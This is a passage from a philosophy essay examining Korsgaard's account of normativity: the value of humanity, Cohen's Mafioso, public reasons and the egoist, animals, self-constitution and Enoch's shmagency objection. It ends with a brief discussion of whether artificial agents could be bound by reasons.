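The fifth step is the hardest to accept. The earlier steps show, at most, that I have to value something, while this one adds that I have to value myself as the one who does the valuing. Korsgaard also changes her wording, from saying in 1992 that you must "endorse" your own humanity to saying in the book, as quoted by Erkan (2025) in *A Reconstruction of Korsgaard on Autonomy's Objective Value*, that you must "value" it. I could endorse my need for a practical identity, in the sense of going along with it, without thinking that this need makes me precious.

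Erkan describes probably the strongest objection to this step, which comes from the political philosopher Andrea Sangiovanni. Even if Korsgaard is right that to value something is to endorse it on reflection, this is a claim about what valuing is, not about what makes things valuable. It does not follow that endorsement, or our capacity for it, is itself valuable. Erkan adds that conferring value on things does not by itself make someone valuable, just as painting a canvas blue does not make the artist blue.

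Korsgaard can reply that her argument does not depend on causes resembling their effects. As Erkan reconstructs her view, my purposes can guide me only if I regard my decisions as having authority for me. I do not have to think consciously about my own worth, but if I thought that none of my decisions ever mattered, I could not consistently treat my choice to become a doctor as a reason to study anatomy. The painter, by contrast, can do her work without any view about her own colour.

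This reply is persuasive if choices are the source of value. But a doctor may say that she studies anatomy because her patients matter, and that they would matter whatever she had chosen. She can then explain her reasons without mentioning her own value. Brown similarly denies that we have to value our human agency to value our more specific identities. He suggests that these identities give us reasons if responding to them promotes our own and others' well-being. In Korsgaard's account, Kant turns to the value of the chooser only after rejecting the idea that goodness is in the objects themselves. So the step to the value of humanity relies on her earlier case against realism, which did not show that realism is false.

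Korsgaard also needs her case against realism to support the move from "I must regard myself as valuable" to "human beings are valuable". A realist will say that a belief could be false even if we cannot do without it. Korsgaard can reply that if there are no independent facts about value, a conclusion that every agent must reach is as correct as a conclusion about value can be.

The conclusion may also be weaker than it sounds. Baehr (2003), in *Korsgaard on the Foundations of Moral Obligation*, argues that the sense in which we must value our own humanity is too weak to support an adequate account of moral obligation. Stern and Watts (2019), in *Valuing humanity*, draw on Kierkegaard to argue that Korsgaard goes too far by giving humanity absolute value, though they think her argument needs this claim. These criticisms are compatible. Valuing my humanity only as something I need in order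 to have reasons is a fairly modest commitment. Valuing it absolutely is a much larger one, which the five steps do not seem to require.

Another difficulty, which Erkan takes from Rae Langton's work on Kant, concerns people who value nothing. On Korsgaard's view, people have value because they confer it on themselves and other things. A woman so depressed that nothing seems worthwhile to her, including herself, would then appear to have no value. Korsgaard could say that the woman still acts for some reasons, perhaps when she eats or answers the telephone, and so implicitly values her humanity. But most of us would think that she matters whether or not she does these things. In *Valuing Our Humanity*, Korsgaard (2021) re-examined her earlier arguments that our power of rational choice has unconditional value because the value of our ends depends on it.

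### The Mafioso

Bratman's *Review of Korsgaard's The Sources of Normativity* (1999) points out that Korsgaard's answer to the normative question involves a general approach to normative claims on what we intend and do. An approach this general has to cover bad identities as well as good ones. In his commentary, Cohen imagines an idealized Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour. When the Mafioso feels an urge to show mercy, he remembers who he is and does what the code requires. He reflects, has a law, and would despise himself for breaking it. He seems to be under the same kind of obligation to kill for the mob as a decent person is to keep a promise.

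Scanlon (2018), in *Ideas of Identity and their Normative Status*, uses the Mafioso case to argue that an identity gives people reasons only if they have reason to have that identity. People have reason to do what their profession requires if they had sufficient reason to enter it and have sufficient reason not to leave. Expectations within a family can create obligations, but those within a demeaning relationship do not. If Scanlon is right, the Mafioso's role gives him no reason to commit murder unless he has good reason to be in the Mafia.

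Korsgaard agrees with Cohen that a law we make for ourselves binds us, in a sense, until we make another, and she concludes that the Mafioso's obligations are real, "not just psychologically but normatively". She calls it the easy way out to say that he feels obligated but isn't. But she thinks he would give up his role if he kept reflecting. If he asked why it matters that he be strong and honour-bound, he would find that it matters only because his own humanity does. If her other arguments succeed, this commits him to valuing humanity in general, which he cannot do as a Mafioso. She says the rest of us should be trying to get him to see this.

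Cohen would not accept that humanity automatically comes first. In a passage Downing quotes, Cohen says that no credible general account of practical identity would put our commitments to principles before our particular loyalties. His own identity includes being Jewish and a Fellow of All Souls College, Oxford. Korsgaard can point out that nobody could have such loyalties without being human, but it doesn't follow that humanity takes priority over them. A violinist could not play without eating, yet food need not matter more to her than music. Brown also argues that obligations based on our humanity need not override the others. In a footnote to the 1992 lectures, Korsgaard herself says that the more fundamental laws do not always trump the less fundamental ones, and that she has no account of how to settle such conflicts.

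Velleman thinks that Korsgaard's answer concedes more than Kant would have. Kant rules out each particular murder by arguing that a killer who acts for a reason must will a general principle of killing, which he cannot do without contradiction. Korsgaard's Mafioso adopted his principle long ago. On Velleman's reading, he doesn't need to will it again when he pulls the trigger, so the contradiction no longer prevents him from acting on it. Together with that principle, his desire to kill an enemy of the mob gives him a genuine reason to do it. His humanity gives him a reason to stop being a Mafioso, but he cannot change who he is immediately, so murder may be what he has most reason to do at that moment.

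Velleman regards this as an improvement on Kant. Critics of Kant often describe hardened people who seem to have no reason to act well, and Korsgaard can admit that such people exist. We can still condemn the Mafioso's murder as immoral, but his irrationality lies in being a person who has reason to commit it. He could drop his gun and walk away. Velleman compares this to a leap of faith, in which the man imagines for a moment that he has no commitment to the mob. The leap would be irrational given all the reasons he has at the time, but it would make him a more rational person.

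Velleman does not claim to know whether Korsgaard intended this, and a defender of hers has good grounds for doubting it. On his reading, an identity is a settled part of a person's psychology that keeps giving him reasons until he manages to change it. But in her *Reply*, in a passage Downing quotes, Korsgaard writes that I can regard myself as the agent of an action only if I identify with my principle of choice when I act. If so, the Mafioso has to side with his code each time he kills, and each time he could ask whether it deserves his support. He kills because he does not reflect far enough. In Korsgaard's view, Hume's method of endorsing our moral nature has the same fault. She can therefore reply to Cohen that the Mafioso's code obligates him only as long as he does not ask whether it deserves his support, while a decent person's promise would still obligate her after she asked the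 same question.

This defence makes murder irrational again, as Kant wanted. It is harder to reconcile with Korsgaard's statement that the Mafioso's obligations are real. Perhaps she means that he would be betraying himself if he broke his code out of weakness, without having thought better of it. That reading is plausible and does not imply that he has sufficient reason to kill. But the defence also has to assume that reflection, carried through, would lead him to leave the mob.

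Bagnoli (2009), in *The Mafioso Case*, tries to explain why it would. She argues that proper reflection requires relating to other people as having equal standing, so someone who cannot do this is not fully autonomous. She does not think reason can force him to be moral on pain of incoherence, but it can offer him a change that would make sense for him to make. The Mafioso may object that this builds morality into the definition of proper reflection. Paul Guyer, quoted by Erkan, makes a similar objection to Korsgaard. Even if rational agents create value by choosing, he sees no reason for them to respect what other agents choose, unless we have already assumed that a rational agent obeys the moral law. The Mafioso could accept all five steps of the argument about his own humanity and still ask why he should value the humanity of the people he kills.

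## Whose reasons bind me, and which agents are bound

Korsgaard raises the Mafioso's question about his victims as an objection to her own view. A quick argument from consistency would extend the value of humanity to other people. If my humanity turns my desires into reasons, I must say that yours does the same for you. She finds arguments of this kind in Nagel's *The Possibility of Altruism* and in *Reason and Morality* by the American philosopher Alan Gewirth. She accepts the usual objection to them, that I can consistently admit that your humanity gives you reasons and still deny that those reasons count for me.

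*Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency* quotes an example from her 2009 book *Self-Constitution*. You and I want the same object, and I think I have a reason to shoot you to get it. I have to admit that you also have a reason to shoot me, so I had better shoot first. On this view, reasons are like toothbrushes, which are all much alike, but each of us needs our own.

Korsgaard adds that even a successful argument from consistency would show only that I owe it to myself, not to you, to treat you in a way that fits the value I place on you. If I tormented you, I would be failing myself. For you to have a claim on me, there have to be public reasons, whose force people can share.

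### Language and the egoist

Korsgaard uses Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument against a private language to argue that reasons are public. Suppose I use "S" for a sensation that only I can have and cannot describe in any other way, even as an itch. If "S" just means whatever makes me feel like saying "S", I can never use it wrongly, so it has no correct use and no meaning. On her reading, to mean something by a word is to lay down a law for its use, which requires someone to make the law and someone who could disobey it.

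She thinks the same holds for reasons. Calling something a reason for an action means that one should act because of it, and a person might fail to. The lawgiver and the subject can be two sides of one person, the self that thinks and the self that acts. So I could have a language or a reason that nobody else happens to share, but I must be able to bind another person to it in the same way I bind myself.

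Korsgaard then argues that we bind each other like this all the time. If I tell you to picture a yellow spot, you will find it hard not to, and if you picture a pink one you will have made a mistake. If I call your name in the street, you can walk on, but then you will be ignoring me. You will probably feel you should offer me a reason, such as being late for an appointment. She takes this to show that I gave you a reason to stop, though you may have had a better one to keep going.

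An egoist, in Korsgaard's sense, may care about other people but thinks that each person's reasons bind only that person. He will say that these examples show only how easily people give in to pressure. This objection is serious for Korsgaard because she had argued against Hume that a feeling can have power over us without having authority. She also mentions how promptly we respond to telephones and doorbells, which gives little reason to think that promptness is a sign of obligation. In a footnote she concedes that other people's demands, like our own inclinations, are strictly speaking only candidates for being reasons.

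In her main reply, Korsgaard imagines that a stranger is tormenting me. I ask him, "How would you like it if someone did that to you?" He realises that he would resent it as well as dislike it, because he would think the other person was obliged to stop. That obligation would come from his objection, and he would have the standing to object simply because he is someone. But I am someone too, so my objection obliges him to stop. He could escape this conclusion only by thinking that his case is special because he is himself. Korsgaard says he cannot really think this, because in hearing my words as words he has already acknowledged that I am someone.

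The appeal to resentment is much more persuasive than the appeal to language. A torturer may understand every word his victim says and make use of it. Wittgenstein's argument, if it works, shows that other people must be able to understand my reasons, but they can understand a reason without being subject to it, just as I can understand another country's tax law without owing tax there.

Korsgaard also describes a student and a teacher who agree to meet at three the next day. She thinks they reason together and reach a single decision, whereas on the egoist's view each consults private reasons and announces a time, repeating this until the times match. Her description is more natural, and it is a good answer to anyone who says that people cannot share reasons. But an egoist may claim only that people need not share reasons, since the teacher could have shut the door on the student.

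Beyleveld, in *Korsgaard v Gewirth on Universalisation*, argues that the appeal to language explains why I should treat someone who behaves like an agent as an agent, but not why I have obligations to her. If I must think that I have a claim on her simply because I am an agent, it follows by logic alone that she has the same claim on me. This seems right about the tormentor. Once he admits that he would have a claim on others, consistency requires him to accept that they have the same claim on him. But it is hard to show that he must admit to having a claim at all, since he could say that he would hate being tormented, and fight back, without thinking that anyone had wronged him.

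Gewirth tried to show that no agent can avoid making such a claim. In Beyleveld's reconstruction, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. When I act for a purpose, I value that purpose enough to pursue it.
2. I must accept that I ought to take the necessary means to my purposes or give them up.
3. Whatever my purposes are, I need certain things in order to act successfully, such as life, health and freedom of action. So I ought to defend my having them.
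4. I cannot keep them if you take them from me. So I must hold that you ought not to interfere with them against my will, which is to claim a right.
5. I must make this claim just because I am an agent. If I based it on some special feature of mine, I would imply that without this feature I would be an agent with no such right.
6. So I must accept that every agent has the same right.

Beyleveld says Korsgaard misdescribes Gewirth's argument as starting from private reasons. The argument makes no assumption about whether reasons are private, and is meant to show that commitments no agent can avoid must hold between agents. Korsgaard took her objection from Williams. He accepts that a right based only on being an agent would belong to every agent, but denies that my needing freedom commits me to claiming a right to it. Beyleveld thinks this objection is sound against an argument Williams constructed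 himself, but not against Gewirth's.

Even in Beyleveld's version, the fourth step is doubtful. A chess player ought to defend her king, but she needn't think that her opponent ought not to attack it. I have a stronger reason to defend my life and freedom than she has to defend her king, because I need them for whatever I do. But that does not yet give you a reason to leave them alone.

A more radical response is that being an agent already involves relations of mutual recognition with others, so no one is an agent first and related to other agents afterwards. Samuel (2022) explores this idea, which goes back to Fichte and Hegel. If it is right, the egoist is wrong about what he is, rather than about what follows from it. But the idea needs its own defence, and Korsgaard's argument starts from a single person reflecting on her desires.

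### Animals

Korsgaard thinks animals can obligate us, even though they cannot ask how we would like it if someone treated us the same way. On her view, pain is painful because we have an urge to fight certain sensations, which is why lying down helps even though the sensations stay the same. A living thing is organised to keep itself in existence, and an animal does this partly by perceiving threats and revolting against them. A hungry animal has a reason to eat, because otherwise it will die, and it perceives this reason without knowing that it has it.

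Korsgaard argues that because my human identity depends on my animal nature, I must value that nature as well. She thinks I can't hear an animal's cry as mere noise, any more than I can a person's words, and that the cry means there is a reason to change the animal's condition. So an animal can obligate me even though it never asks whether its impulses are reasons and has no obligations itself. She only sketches this argument, and it has the same gap as her argument about people, since a hunter can recognise a cry of pain without accepting that it gives him a reason to stop.

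### Being one agent

In *Self-Constitution*, Korsgaard restates her theory as an account of what makes a creature a single agent. Chappell (2010), in *Book Review. Self-Constitution*, explains that Korsgaard thinks people constitute themselves by acting. A person unifies herself by choosing on principle, and she has to keep doing so, just as a giraffe has to go on living as a giraffe.

*Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency* illustrates Korsgaard's comparison between a person and a state. If a Canadian pundit demands that Iran stop developing nuclear technology, only the pundit has made the demand. If the foreign minister demands it, Canada has demanded it, because its constitution gives the minister authority to speak for the country. Similarly, a desire that moves my body without my assent is only a force at work in me. I act when I endorse the desire on a principle that represents me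 as a whole.

The principles of practical reason are therefore standards that anyone who acts is already trying to meet, a view called constitutivism. A builder needs no further reason to make a house that keeps out the weather, because doing so is part of building a house. Constitutivism seems to make wrongdoing impossible, because behaviour that broke the principles would not be action at all. Korsgaard answers that a defective action is still an action, just as a bad house is still a house, and that bad principles unify a person less well than good ones.

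Korsgaard's example of poor unity is Jeremy, a student who sits down to study but goes for a walk because he is restless. He goes into a shop to look at a book, but before he finds it he leaves with a friend for a bar, and he goes home with a headache before his beer arrives. *Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency* objects that Jeremy does follow a principle, acting on his strongest desire. A just person could have the same evening if the book were a rare present for his father and the friend were someone he hoped to win over. Korsgaard's earlier argument shows at most that an agent needs some principle, so she still needs to show that agents must aim at a richer kind of unity and that only morality provides it.

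Chappell doubts the connection between a unified self and morality because of the painter Paul Gauguin, who left his family to paint in Tahiti and seems to have made himself more unified by acting badly. Chappell suggests that Korsgaard might ask which Gauguin is the real one, the man who made the marriage vow or the man who now rejects it, but thinks this sounds as much like an existentialist's question as a Kantian's.

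The 2009 book also contains a new argument for public reasons. It uses Parfit's example of a young socialist Russian nobleman who plans to give the peasants his estates when he inherits them. He expects to be more conservative by then, so he signs a contract that only his wife can revoke and makes her promise not to, even if he begs her to. Korsgaard thinks he is at war with himself, because he treats his older self's reasons as obstacles. To remain one agent over time, he has to regard his reasons as having force for his past and future selves, which on her view means regarding them as public.

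*Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency* answers with the example of a different nobleman, who believes that every nobleman ought to give his estates to his own serfs. His reason is private because it doesn't require him to do anything about anyone else's estates. But it applies to him for life, so he can judge that his older self will be wrong to keep the land. A person could have lasting reasons of this kind without sharing any with other people.

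### Why be an agent?

Korsgaard thinks we have no choice about being agents, because we cannot avoid choosing. David Enoch attacked this step of constitutivism in *Agency, Shmagency* (2006). He grants that agency may have the standards constitutivists say it has. Chess has standards too, but the fact that advancing my rook is the right move gives me no reason to advance it if I should be running out of a collapsing building. Enoch imagines someone who is happy to be a shmagent, "a nonagent who is very similar to agents", and who asks why he should be an agent instead. If there is a reason, it must come from something other than the nature of agency, and if there isn't, he has no reason to follow the standards of agency.

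In *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, Ferrero (2009) replies that agency is unlike chess in two ways. First, every other activity falls under agency, since we play chess intentionally and also give it up intentionally. Second, I can stop playing chess to consider whether to play, but I have to use my agency to consider whether to be an agent. Even someone contemplating suicide is looking for a good enough reason. A creature that was truly indifferent to reasons could not raise Enoch's challenge, even if it could recite the words.

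Enoch suggested that the sceptic might play the game of agency under protest. Ferrero answers that a person can merely pretend to play chess, perhaps at gunpoint, but nobody can merely pretend to be an agent, because pretending is itself something a person does for a reason.

In *The Shmagency Question*, Silverstein (2015) also defends constitutivism but thinks it is a mistake to call agency inescapable, because we escape it whenever we fall asleep. We may have to exercise agency in order to give it up, but that doesn't make it inescapable, just as an office isn't inescapable because we have to do something in it to leave. Silverstein argues that the reply to Enoch's question depends on who is asking. A soldier deciding whether to throw herself on a grenade is an agent asking whether to remain one, and the standards of agency determine the answer, even if the answer is that she should jump.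 A nonagent does nothing for reasons, so there are no reasons for it to ask about. *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* similarly argues that agency can give agents authoritative reasons even if there is no further reason to be an agent.

This may count as an answer by Korsgaard's own standard, because continuing to ask why becomes incoherent. Prichard also told people to stop asking, but constitutivists can explain why there is nothing left to ask. Ferrero admits that this disarms the sceptic without refuting him.

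However, the question that lapses is why anyone should heed reasons at all. The person whom morality requires to face death is already an agent, and she wants to know instead whether this requirement is one of her reasons. Ferrero deliberately leaves aside whether anyone can derive substantive norms from the nature of agency. Korsgaard's derivation depends on public reasons, so the replies to Enoch cannot make up for the weakness of her case against the egoist.

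Her account of bad action also raises Enoch's question again in another form. If agency comes in degrees, someone can ask why he should be a good agent and not just an adequate one. A builder wants his house to keep out the rain, but he may settle for a leaky one he can afford. The Mafioso is unified enough to run his business. If Korsgaard tells him his actions are defective as actions, he may agree and say he cares more about other things.

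### Aliens and artificial agents

Korsgaard means her argument to bind any agent that has to decide whether its impulses are reasons. She says that the alien scientists Williams imagined would share our most general normative concepts, such as right and good, because they must have asked what they ought to believe in order to investigate anything. They might still answer such questions differently, because they might think of themselves differently.

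An artificial agent that faced the same kind of decision would be bound in the same way, but good behaviour would not prove that it was bound. Sanwoolu (2025), in *Kantian deontology for AI*, argues that Kantian ethics could guide the alignment of AI systems even if they are not moral agents. Such a system would do what a norm requires without being obligated to, whereas a person who lies violates an obligation they do have.

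Other recent work considers what more an artificial agent would need. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026), which draws on Korsgaard's 2009 book, asks whether the agent revises its commitments in response to reasons or only executes instructions. On Jo's Kantian view in *Can AI Will?*, a moral agent must ascribe desires to itself, however intelligent it is. In *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, Fleig-Goldstein (2026) proposes a test based on how well a system adapts itself in pursuing a goal. But a system could adapt well without asking whether the goal was worth pursuing, which is the question that matters to Korsgaard.

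In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) denies that language models are guided by reasons, partly because learned probabilities fully describe how they work. Korsgaard could not rely on that argument, since she thinks people must decide as if they were free even if all their thoughts have causes. On her account, it matters whether the system itself has to decide what to treat as a reason.
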